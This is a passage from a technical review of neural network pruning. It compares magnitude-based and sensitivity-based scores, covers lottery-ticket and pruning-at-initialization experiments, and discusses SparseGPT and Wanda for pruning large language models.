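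The sensitivity scores were better than magnitude by about 50 percentage points before retraining, but by half a point at most afterwards. In the two CIFAR-10 networks, the difference in training loss between magnitude and the second-order score disappeared after one pass through the training data. These figures are the best results for each score, and only the sensitivity scores had extra settings to tune, so the comparison probably favours them slightly.

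Laurent and colleagues also checked whether the runs with the smallest rise in loss after pruning ended up with the smallest error. The rank correlation was 0.67 for the MNIST network, but 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the ResNet. This is stronger evidence than Feng and colleagues got from random masks, because Laurent and colleagues' masks came from real scores and varied widely in the initial damage they did.

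Retraining can even out the differences between reasonable choices of which weights to remove, but at these sparsities it can't make up for removing them at random. When Laurent and colleagues did this, the MNIST network still had an error of 47% after retraining, and the CIFAR-10 networks never recovered.

The retraining schedule can matter as much as the score. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, revisited a basic method that removes the filters with the smallest total weight. Its inventors had retrained with a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.001. Other papers had used 0.01, which works much better. With an improved schedule, the old method reached 75.24% accuracy on ResNet-50 while cutting computation by a factor of 2.31. A newer method based on a first-order Taylor score had a reported accuracy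 of 74.50% with a factor of 1.82.

A published lead of half a point over magnitude pruning is therefore weak evidence for a new score unless both methods started from the same network and used the same retraining. This comparison doesn't prove that magnitude is the better score, though, because the other results came from papers with their own retraining schedules.

### Removing many weights at once

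A Taylor approximation is reliable only for small changes, and removing 95% of the weights is a very large change. Laurent and colleagues therefore removed the weights in up to 140 steps and recalculated the scores at each step, without retraining in between. This greatly reduced the damage from pruning with each of the sensitivity scores. Magnitude pruning gave the same result however many steps they used, because the surviving weights kept their sizes.

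Removing fewer weights per step as the network shrank also helped. Removing a fixed share of the remaining weights at each step reaches 95.6% sparsity in 140 steps if the share is about 2.2%, or in 14 steps if it is 20%. When the researchers instead removed a fixed number of weights at each step, they needed roughly ten times as many steps to do equally well, because the last few steps then delete a large part of what is left.

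Another remedy was to add a multiple of w² to each sensitivity score, which discourages the removal of large weights. As that multiple grows, the ranking turns into the magnitude ranking. We can therefore think of magnitude pruning as a very cautious form of sensitivity pruning. For any given number of deletions, removing the smallest weights minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the weights. This is sensible when the change is too large for the Taylor estimate to be reliable. Laurent and colleagues point out that two recent second-order methods had used only six pruning steps.

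Better estimates for single weights would not fully solve the problem of choosing which weights to delete together. In the master's thesis *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) set each of the 200 weights in the first layer of a small MNIST network to zero in turn and measured the change in loss. The loss fell for about 35% of them. Deleting the two weights whose individual removal lowered the loss most reduced it throughout training. Deleting the top ten reduced the loss early in training but later raised it, in some cases by more than deleting ten weights at random.

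Those single-weight effects were exact, so the failure must have come from interactions between the deleted weights. When Evci deleted 160 of the 200 weights, ranking by the absolute value of the effect worked better than ranking by the signed value. Ranking by magnitude usually worked best, and its results fluctuated least. The layer was tiny and Evci did not retrain after the deletions, but the experiment shows that ranking weights by their exact individual effects can work less well than ranking by magnitude when most of the weights are deleted.

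### Why large weights tend to matter

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, looked for a connection between a weight's size and what it contributes to learning. They used gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at the rate −g. The loss L then falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) relates this to how far the weights have moved by time T:

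‖w(T) − w(0)‖² ≤ T × (L(0) − L(T))

The left side is the squared distance between the final and starting weights. Networks usually start with weights close to zero, so this is roughly the sum of the squared final weights. Large weights are therefore possible only if the loss has fallen a lot. In Lubana and Dick's networks, a filter's size and its distance from its starting point had a correlation of 0.994.

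They conclude that a network pruned by magnitude will learn faster, because it keeps the weights that have contributed most to reducing the loss. The inequality doesn't prove this, because it bounds a total and gives no ranking of individual weights. By the same reasoning, a single weight that ends up a distance d from its start must account for at least d²/T of the fall in loss. But this is a minimum, and a weight that moved away and came back may account for much more. A weight's past contribution to learning can also differ from the effect of removing it now, as Li and colleagues found when they rescaled layers before training.

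The same framework shows what the first-order score measures. The squared weight w² changes at the rate −2wg, so |w·g| is half the speed at which w² is changing. Pruning by |w·g| therefore removes the weights whose squares are changing most slowly, whether the weights are large or small. A weight that has settled at its best value of 2 has a gradient near zero, and therefore a score near zero, even though deleting it could greatly increase the loss.

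To compare the two scores, Lubana and Dick started with untrained networks and removed filters in 1, 5 or 25 rounds, with one pass through the training data before each round. They then trained what was left. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Each cell of the table gives two final accuracies, first for pruning by magnitude and then for pruning by the first-order score.

| Network (unpruned accuracy) | Filters removed | 1 round | 5 rounds | 25 rounds |
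|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: VGG-13 (93.1%) | 75% | 92.05 / 92.01 | 92.32 / 91.43 | 92.06 / 91.53 |
| CIFAR-10: MobileNet (92.3%) | 75% | 91.71 / 91.17 | 91.76 / 90.99 | 91.52 / 90.96 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-56 (93.1%) | 60% | 91.41 / 91.09 | 91.80 / 91.39 | 91.95 / 91.47 |
| CIFAR-100: VGG-13 (69.6%) | 65% | 67.89 / 68.61 | 69.31 / 67.88 | 68.31 / 68.11 |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet (69.1%) | 65% | 68.01 / 67.16 | 68.33 / 67.21 | 67.58 / 67.31 |
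| CIFAR-100: ResNet-56 (71.0%) | 50% | 66.92 / 66.88 | 68.04 / 67.11 | 68.75 / 67.74 |

Magnitude did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 1.4 percentage points. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, and for VGG-13 on CIFAR-100 with 25 rounds, the paper's appendix gives a different figure that would put the first-order score ahead. The results also come from networks that had barely begun to train. With a single round on ResNet-56, removing a random half of the filters in every layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while choosing them by magnitude lowered it by 4.1.

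Lubana and Dick got better results by combining the two scores. Multiplying |w·g| by the size of the weight beat the first-order score in all 18 cases in their main table and magnitude in 14. A score with more derivatives could do very badly. GraSP multiplies weights, gradients and the Hessian to find removals that would increase the gradients, which is meant to help the pruned network learn faster. In its plain form, it tended to select the filters whose removal raised the loss most, and with 25 rounds of pruning it reduced ResNet-56 to chance accuracy on CIFAR-100. Ranking by the absolute value of the same quantity gave 68% accuracy.

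Weight decay strengthens the connection between size and sensitivity. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which has the same effect as adding ½λw² to the loss for each weight, where λ is a small constant. When training settles, the gradient of this added term cancels the gradient g of the original loss, so g = −λw. The first-order score |w·g| is then λw², which ranks weights exactly as magnitude does. With the curvature h included, the estimated effect of removing a weight is (λ + ½h)w², so differences in curvature can still change the order.

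Weight decay shrinks weights most where the curvature of the loss is low. If the loss is quadratic in a weight, with curvature h, weight decay with coefficient λ leaves that weight at h/(h + λ) times the value that would minimise the loss. With the λ of 0.0005 that Laurent and colleagues used, a weight with a curvature of 0.05 keeps 99% of its size, while one with a curvature of 0.00005 keeps only 9%. Deleting small weights therefore removes many that the loss hardly depends on. Weight decay does little to make magnitude reflect curvature among the other weights, because it barely changes any weight whose curvature is far above λ.

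Weight decay also reduces the rescaling problem from the previous section. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change what the network computes, but it changes the sum of the squared weights. That sum is smallest when the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. In a plain ReLU network, weight decay pushes each neuron towards that balance, so training doesn't normally produce the extreme differences in scale that made magnitude pruning fail in Gonon and colleagues' test.

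### Comparing weights from different layers

Even with weight decay, a weight of 0.01 may be small for one layer and large for another. Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each layer, equal to the standard deviation of the layer's weights times a chosen factor. To guide their choice, they pruned each layer on its own and measured how much accuracy fell. The first layer of AlexNet was the most sensitive, so it got the lowest threshold. In VGG-16, the first layer kept 58% of its weights and the largest layer kept 4%.

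They therefore ranked the weights within each layer by magnitude, but decided how many to remove from each layer by measuring how removing weights affected the network. Measuring this for each layer is feasible because a network has few layers. The best-known early success of magnitude pruning thus relied partly on sensitivity.

Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2020, automatically chooses how much to prune from each layer. Each weight's score is its square divided by the sum of the squares of all the weights in the same layer that are at least as large, including itself. In a layer with weights 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 9/9. Multiplying the whole layer by ten would not change them. The largest weight in every layer always scores 1, so a single threshold for the whole network can't delete an entire layer, whereas plain magnitude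 pruning did so in Li and colleagues' rescaled networks. Within each layer, LAMP still ranks weights by magnitude.

Magnitude pruning doesn't always need to treat layers differently. Gale and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer of their translation model, and magnitude still did best at high sparsity. The best way to divide pruning among layers also depends on whether the engineer wants to save weights or computation. When Blalock and colleagues pruned ResNet-18, a single threshold for the whole network gave higher accuracy for a given number of weights, while pruning every layer equally gave higher accuracy for a given amount of computation.

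### When another task has set the weights

The argument from gradient flow depends on weights starting near zero, so that their final sizes reflect how training changed them. They don't start near zero when a pretrained language model is fine-tuned for a narrower task. Most of a weight's size then comes from the earlier training on general text, and a large weight may be irrelevant to the new task.

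Movement pruning, which Sanh, Wolf and Rush introduced in 2020, addresses this by summing −w·g during fine-tuning and keeping the weights with the highest totals. Lubana and Dick's equation implies that, in gradient flow, −w·g is half the rate at which w² changes. If we ignore the effect of masking weights along the way, the total is therefore half the increase in w² since fine-tuning began. A weight that shrinks from 2 to 1.5 scores −0.875, and one that grows from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.12, so movement pruning would keep the second weight over the first, while magnitude pruning would do the opposite. The two methods would agree if all the weights had started at zero.

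In tests on the language model BERT, magnitude pruning performed well at moderate sparsity, but movement pruning did much better when only a small percentage of the weights remained.

*Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (Nowak, Grooten and colleagues, 2023) found a similar divide between training image networks from scratch and fine-tuning them. The study included about 7,000 training runs, mostly with networks that repeatedly drop some weights and grow others during training. When networks kept a fifth of their weights or fewer, magnitude had the best average rank, and |w·g| usually did no better and often did worse. But |w·g| performed better when the team fine-tuned a network called EfficientNet. In less sparse networks, the best score on average was |w|/|g|, which favours large weights that have stopped changing and so, unlike |w·g|, counts a large gradient against a weight.

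Second-order methods have also beaten magnitude pruning in large networks, even after retraining. WoodFisher (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to networks with millions of weights by estimating the Hessian from the gradients of individual examples and dividing it into blocks small enough to invert. On ResNet-50, it gave higher accuracy than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. The Optimal BERT Surgeon (oBERT; Kurtic et al., 2022) adapted this approach to BERT and outperformed both magnitude and movement pruning.

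Both methods prune gradually and recalculate their scores as they go, which fits Laurent and colleagues' finding that Taylor scores need small steps. Both methods also account for interactions within each block.

Later in 2022, Kurtic and Alistarh carefully tuned the retraining schedule for magnitude pruning on BERT. Magnitude pruning then matched or beat most of the more complex methods, including movement pruning. Poorly tuned retraining had made magnitude look worse on BERT than it was, as it had on ResNet-50.

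## What do lottery tickets show about large weights?

A trained weight's size depends on its random starting value and on how training changed it. Lottery ticket experiments separate these two influences, which magnitude pruning alone does not. Researchers train a network, keep only the weights that end up large, reset them to their starting values and train again. The results suggest that a large trained weight is informative mainly because of how training changed it. Scores computed before training mostly help researchers decide how many weights to keep in each layer, and are of little help in choosing which ones.

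### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Researchers used to find that a pruned network learned poorly if they trained it again from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that it could learn well if it started from the right values. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest trained weights, usually 20% of those that remain.
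4. Set every surviving weight back to its saved starting value, then repeat from step 2.

Only the mask passes from one round to the next. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so fifteen rounds leave about 3.5% of the original weights.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was over 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% were left. They then kept the masks but drew new random starting values. These networks fell below the full network's accuracy with 21% of the weights left, and at that size they took 2.5 times as long to reach their lowest loss as the networks with the original values.

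The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. A subnetwork that does this from its original starting values is called a winning ticket.

The hypothesis claims only that such a subnetwork exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one without first training the full network, or imply that the trained full network relies on that subnetwork and ignores the rest. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but they described this as untested. If this were true, interpretability researchers could learn a great deal from that subnetwork alone. But a subnetwork that can learn a task by itself may solve it differently from the full network, as in Mozer and Smolensky's toy-train experiment.

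Frankle and Carbin found that the winning weights moved further during training than other weights, so they did not simply start close to their final values. This is partly a selection effect, because most weights start near zero and have to move a long way to end up large.

### Larger networks need a head start

The procedure failed on deeper networks trained with their usual settings. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 ticket reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which was 2.4 points below the full network and only 0.6 points above a randomly pruned one. A ResNet-20 ticket with 16.8% of its weights was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network and no better than a randomly pruned one.

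Rewinding fixed this. It resets the surviving weights to the values they had after a short period of training, rather than to their starting values. The tickets then matched the full network. The period was about 500 of 63,000 training steps for ResNet-20, 1,000 for VGG-16, and roughly the first 5% of training for ResNet-50.

To find out why, the researchers trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the examples in different random orders. They then gradually blended the weights of one trained copy into the other and measured the error along the way. If the error hardly rises, the two copies have reached essentially the same solution, which means the starting point had already determined it. At the highest sparsities tested, tickets matched the full network only when they passed this test. LeNet passed it from the start, while the larger networks passed only after some training.

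This is a correlation, but it has a plausible explanation. A mask records which weights were large in one solution. If training can still reach a different solution, the mask may keep the wrong weights for that solution.

### Signs and zeros

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) compared nine rules for choosing which weights to keep, based on each weight's starting and final values. The experiments used LeNet and three small image networks with up to six convolutional layers. Keeping the weights with the largest final values worked well, as expected. Keeping the weights whose size had grown the most worked just as well, and slightly better on two of the networks. Rules that kept small weights did worse than random choice.

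The growth rule does not favour a weight for starting large, so its success suggests that magnitude pruning works because a weight's size after training reflects how training changed it. Movement pruning, which also favours weights that have grown, relies on the same information.

The researchers then changed the surviving weights' starting values in three ways: drawing new random values, shuffling the old ones within each layer, and giving every surviving weight in a layer the same size. All three made the tickets worse. But when each weight also kept its original sign, all three worked about as well as the original values. The starting sizes therefore hardly mattered as long as the signs were kept. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training has difficulty moving a weight through zero.

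They also tested whether it matters that pruned weights are set to zero. When they froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead, the networks usually did worse, except at high sparsity. Their explanation is that weights with small final values are often ones that training was already shrinking, so setting them to zero has much the same effect as training them. For example, if training takes a weight from 0.30 to 0.05, setting it to zero leaves it 0.05 from its trained value, while resetting it to its starting value leaves it 0.25 away.

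To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. These networks matched ordinary tickets at low sparsity and beat them at high sparsity. Reversing the rule, by setting pruned weights to zero only if they had moved away from it, did worse than choosing the zeros at random.

A mask can make even an untrained network perform well. LeNet with random weights classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance level. Applying the mask from a trained copy to the untrained weights raised accuracy to nearly 40%. Accuracy reached about 80% when the mask favoured weights that were large after training and had kept their original sign. Zhou and colleagues reached 95.3% by optimising the mask directly, without ever training the weights. Later researchers extended this to much larger networks. *Uncovering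 a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an untrained Wide ResNet-50 containing a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

If the deleted weights had not affected the network's output, deleting them would have left accuracy at 10%. So a pruned network can perform well because of both the weights its mask removed and the weights it kept.

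### Three scores for untrained networks

Finding a ticket takes many rounds of training, so researchers proposed three sensitivity scores meant to identify one before training. As before, g is the gradient and H is the Hessian.

| Method | Score for a weight w | Which weights it removes |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | size of w × g | Lowest scores, in one step |
| GraSP | −w × (Hg) | Highest scores, in one step |
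| SynFlow | size of w × ∂R/∂(size of w) | Lowest scores, over 100 rounds |

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, imagined multiplying each weight by a switch that is 1 when the connection is on and 0 when it is off. When the switch is on, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is w·g, the weight times its gradient. The absolute value of this derivative is the first-order score that others had used on trained networks. SNIP divides every score by the total, which doesn't change the ranking, and needs only one batch of about a hundred examples. Lee and colleagues claimed that the method finds the connections that matter for the task.

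Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that an untrained network's loss is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. They wanted to preserve the network's ability to learn. Under gradient flow, this depends on the sum of the squared gradients, gᵀg. Changing the weights by δ changes this sum by about 2δᵀHg, and deleting a weight w sets its δ to −w. The GraSP score is the resulting change without the factor of 2. A high score means that deleting the weight should make the gradients larger, so GraSP deletes the weights with the highest scores. With this score, they removed 80% of VGG-16's weights before training it on ImageNet and lost 1.6 points of accuracy.

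SynFlow, introduced in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020), scores weights without training data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, sets every input to 1 and computes each weight's score from the sum of the outputs. In a simple network, the score adds up the products of these absolute values along every path through the weight, as in Gonon and colleagues' rescaling-invariant score.

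### Why a score can delete a whole layer

These scores have to rank weights from different layers against each other, which can lead to layer collapse. This occurs when pruning removes every weight in one layer even though removable weights remain elsewhere. No signal can then pass through that layer, so the network can't learn.

Tanaka and colleagues traced the problem to a conservation law. In a ReLU network, a neuron's incoming weights have the same total score as its outgoing weights. For example, a neuron might have one incoming weight of 2, fed by an input of 1, and two outgoing weights of 0.1 and 0.3 that lead straight to the output. The two paths contribute 0.2 and 0.6 to R, so the outgoing weights score 0.2 and 0.6. The incoming weight is on both paths, so it scores 0.8.

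If we ignore biases, every layer of a simple network therefore has the same total score, so a weight in a large layer scores lower on average. In the version of VGG-19 that Frankle and Carbin used, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million, so the average weight in the last layer would score about 1,360 times lower than the average weight in the first. The law is exact for signed w·g and for SynFlow's score. SNIP and GraSP follow the same pattern closely, so they remove the largest layer first when a single threshold applies to the whole network. A weight's low score may reflect the size of its layer more than the weight itself.

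Recalculating the scores as pruning proceeds largely solves this. When a layer loses weights, the remaining weights share the same total, so their scores rise. Tanaka and colleagues proved that positive scores obeying the law will avoid layer collapse wherever possible if each round removes few enough weights. In practice, 100 rounds were enough for SynFlow, which did best among the methods they tested once they removed more than about 97% of the weights.

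Training may protect lottery tickets by rebalancing the layers between rounds of pruning. In gradient flow, the sum of squared weights grows by the same amount in every layer, so weights in large layers end up smaller on average. When pruning shrinks a layer, further training can therefore raise the average size of its remaining weights.

### Shuffling the mask

A pruning score determines both how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. In 2020, two groups separated these effects by shuffling masks. If a mask keeps 300 of a layer's 1,000 weights, the shuffled mask keeps a random 300 from that layer. If the original mask kept the important weights, shuffling it should lower accuracy.

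Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested shuffling on four image networks pruned before training with SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude. Shuffling never lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. SynFlow tended to remove whole neurons, up to 69% of them in one network, and shuffling largely undid this. Drawing new starting values for the surviving weights made no difference for any of the four methods.

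They also reversed each ranking and kept the weights originally ranked least important. This lowered accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow but made no difference for GraSP, which undermines the explanation for why GraSP works. The drop for the other three doesn't show that their top-ranked weights were important, because reversing a ranking also changes how many weights each layer keeps.

All four methods generally beat random pruning, so their choice of layer sizes was useful. But they did much worse than magnitude pruning after training. On VGG-16, random pruning before training could remove 20% of the weights without reducing the final accuracy, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59%, and magnitude pruning after training could remove 93.1%.

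Magnitude pruning before training often did about as well as the sensitivity scores, even though the weights' sizes are random at that stage. This happens because standard initialization methods give the weights a different spread in each layer. A single threshold therefore removes a larger share of the weights from some layers than from others, and those proportions happen to work well. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

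Shuffling does hurt magnitude pruning after training. Magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow all gave better results when the network trained for longer before pruning, and shuffling then began to hurt them too. Random pruning did not improve with the extra training. The formulas themselves therefore don't cause the poor results before training. The weights and gradients probably don't yet contain enough information about which weights will matter.

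That information can take a long time to appear. Masks from fully trained networks worked well when the researchers applied them to the weights after only 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Masks based on the sizes of the weights at the time of pruning did not work equally well until 25,000 to 36,000 steps.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently ran the same shuffling test and added another. They chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. For SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets reset to their starting values, accuracy was as good as with masks chosen using the real data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SNIP finds connections that matter for the task, since the scrambled data did not contain that task.

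Su and colleagues used larger networks with standard training settings and no rewinding, conditions under which lottery tickets had already failed. The tickets' failure in their experiments therefore doesn't refute Frankle and Carbin's results on small networks.

They then stopped using scores and chose at random which weights to keep in each layer. A simple formula set the share to keep, with smaller shares in deeper layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing 98% of the weights.

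| Network and dataset (unpruned accuracy) | SNIP | GraSP | Random weights, fixed layer shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 (93.7) | 81.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 (72.6) | 10.8 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet (61.6) | 9.4 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 (94.6) | 87.9 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 (74.6) | 48.0 | 59.3 | 60.1 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet (62.9) | 32.1 | 39.4 | 43.9 |

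The random choice beat SNIP in all six cases and GraSP in four. We would expect SNIP's very low figures for VGG19 if some layers had lost almost all their weights.

The result was different for trained weights. Su and colleagues pruned a trained ResNet32 to 95% sparsity by magnitude, then retrained it on CIFAR-10 starting from the remaining weights' trained values. It reached 93.0% accuracy. When they shuffled those values among the remaining positions in each layer before retraining, accuracy fell to 91.3%, about the same as when they reset the weights to their initial values.

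Well-chosen layer sizes and selection by trained magnitude also worked well together. When Su and colleagues used their formula for the layer sizes and kept the largest trained weights within each layer, a ResNet32 reached 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 98% sparsity. Ordinary magnitude pruning with the same retraining gave 59.2%. Choosing weights at random with the same layer sizes gave 60.1%, although those networks also started from untrained values.

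Pruning by a score can produce a good network without identifying important weights. The same could happen when interpretability researchers use a score to select attention heads for a circuit. If the circuit performs well, a fair test would compare it with random circuits that have the same number of heads in each layer.

### Can any method pick individual weights before training?

Frankle and colleagues left open whether the four methods had failed because of their scores or because it is impossible to identify which individual weights to keep so early. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) is evidence that it is possible. Its method searches for a mask by learning a probability of keeping each weight, instead of calculating a score once. On ResNet-20, its masks performed better than shuffled versions, particularly at high sparsity,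 even when the search was done before training. New starting values and reversed rankings also made the results worse. The layer sizes were similar to those from other methods, so the advantage came from the choice of individual weights.

Results for tickets found by training are still mixed. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applied the procedure to networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Shuffling the tickets' masks within layers left accuracy roughly unchanged on ResNet18 and VGG11. The gap between tickets and random masks was largest on ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images, so results from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers.

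Newer scores haven't removed the advantage of pruning later. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, combined the gradient with an estimate of curvature based on squared gradients. They found that a single pass through the training data before pruning was enough to overcome layer collapse. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) studied networks that choose which examples people should label next. There, three methods for pruning before training did moderately worse than the unpruned network but clearly better than random pruning.

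*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) suggests that a good mask keeps starting weights that are already close to the patterns training will form. It compared random masks with masks found by Optimal Brain Surgeon in small networks, where features correspond to known patterns of positive and negative weights. Among the places where a pattern eventually formed, 69.3% already had a near match in the starting weights under the Optimal Brain Surgeon mask, compared with 54.6% under a random mask. The two masks left almost the same number of near matches overall, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon mask kept more of the ones that training later used. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a ticket depends on the signs of its starting weights.

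## Why does weight size alone fail in large language models?

Magnitude pruning worked well in image networks partly because retraining repaired the damage. Engineers usually prune large language models in one step with little or no retraining, so the damage from removing the wrong weights remains. In these models, a few inputs to each layer are also far larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Ranking weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of their input fixes most of the problem.

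Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed the smallest weights from every layer of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, without retraining it. The model kept its accuracy with up to 10% of the weights removed, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. Removing 50% raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.35 to about 43,000. Their own method, *SparseGPT*, removed the same share without retraining and gave a perplexity of 8.21.

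The lack of retraining can't fully explain why magnitude pruning fails in large language models, because Han and colleagues removed half of AlexNet's weights without retraining before its accuracy fell. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either, since at 50% sparsity magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of about 12,000 on the 13-billion-parameter OPT model but 168 on the 30-billion-parameter one.

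### Small weights on large inputs

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Each column of a matrix holds the weights for one input, and each row those for one output. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a 2022 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that in models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few inputs are roughly 100 times as large as the others. These large inputs, called outlier dimensions, occur at particular positions in the list, and setting them to zero makes the model much worse at predicting text.

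A weight's effect depends on the size of its input, which magnitude pruning ignores. If an input is 100 times as large, a weight one hundredth the size makes the same contribution, so useful weights in columns that multiply unusually large inputs can easily be small.

### SparseGPT

SparseGPT treats each layer as a separate problem. If W is the layer's weight matrix and X holds the inputs it receives on the calibration data, the aim is to find a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimises the change in the layer's output:

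‖WX − ŴX‖²

This error is quadratic in the weights, so Optimal Brain Surgeon's formulas for removing a weight and adjusting the others are exact. The Hessian H is proportional to XXᵀ, which contains the products of every pair of inputs, summed over the calibration data. All the rows start with this Hessian because every output neuron receives the same inputs.

The difficulty is that the rows soon lose different weights, and each row then needs its own inverse Hessian. For a square matrix with d rows, the computation would grow as d⁴. SparseGPT reduces this to d³ by working through the columns in a fixed order:

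1. Run 128 passages of text through the model and compute the layer's inverse Hessian.
2. In the next 128 columns, mark the weights with the lowest w²/[H⁻¹]qq for removal, where q is the weight's column.
3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set the marked weights to zero and adjust the weights further to the right in the same rows to compensate.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no columns are left, then move on to the next layer.

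Only weights to the right can change, so the adjustable columns at each step are the same for every row, and all rows can share one series of inverse Hessians. However, the weights on the left can no longer help to compensate. Frantar and Alistarh pruned the 175-billion-parameter models in about four hours on a single graphics processor.

SparseGPT selects weights to remove from 128 columns at a time because of the outlier dimensions. All the weights in one column have the same [H⁻¹]qq, so within a column the score ranks weights by magnitude. Removing the same share from each column would prune outlier columns as heavily as the others. Comparing weights across a block lets SparseGPT keep more of the weights in outlier columns.

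### Wanda

Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

|w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the weight's input over the calibration data. Within each row, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. It then calculates the inputs to the next layer using the pruned weights.

Setting a weight w to zero changes the neuron's output by wx for each value x of the weight's input. The squares of these changes add up to w²‖x‖², which is the weight's effect on the layer's output error. The curvature h of this error along the weight is 2‖x‖², so the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, ½hw², is also w²‖x‖². Wanda's score is the square root of this saliency, so it ranks weights in the same order. Sun and colleagues point out that SparseGPT's score reduces to the same saliency if we ignore the products of different inputs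 and a small constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable.

Le Cun and colleagues used the loss of the whole network, so their curvature included a factor c for the receiving neuron. Wanda omits this factor because it is based only on the layer's own output. Comparing weights within a row makes the omission matter less, since those weights all feed the same neuron, but the factor differs between examples, so it doesn't cancel exactly. Sun and colleagues found that comparing within rows helped in language models but not in image classifiers, so the shared neuron probably doesn't fully explain why it helps.

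The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity for LLaMA and LLaMA-2, two families of language models from Meta.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

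Wanda did about as well as SparseGPT without adjusting the remaining weights. Computing Wanda's scores for LLaMA 7B took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Neither time includes running the calibration text through the model.

Adjusting the surviving weights after choosing the mask lowered the perplexity of magnitude-pruned LLaMA 7B from 17.59 to 12.56, still much higher than Wanda's. In Yu and colleagues' MobileNet experiment, a similar adjustment had been enough to make removing the smallest weights work as well as removing the jointly chosen set. Wanda gained nothing from the adjustment at 50% sparsity, but at 70% its perplexity fell from 84.5 to 29.7, so the adjustment becomes valuable when pruning does more damage.

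### Magnitude goes wrong between columns

Sun and colleagues also varied which weights they compared with each other when choosing which to remove. They pruned LLaMA 7B to 50% sparsity with each score and left the remaining weights unchanged.

| Weights compared | Magnitude | SparseGPT's score | Wanda's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole layer | 17.29 | 7.91 | 7.95 |
| Within each row (same output) | 13.41 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
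| Within each column (same input) | 8.86 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

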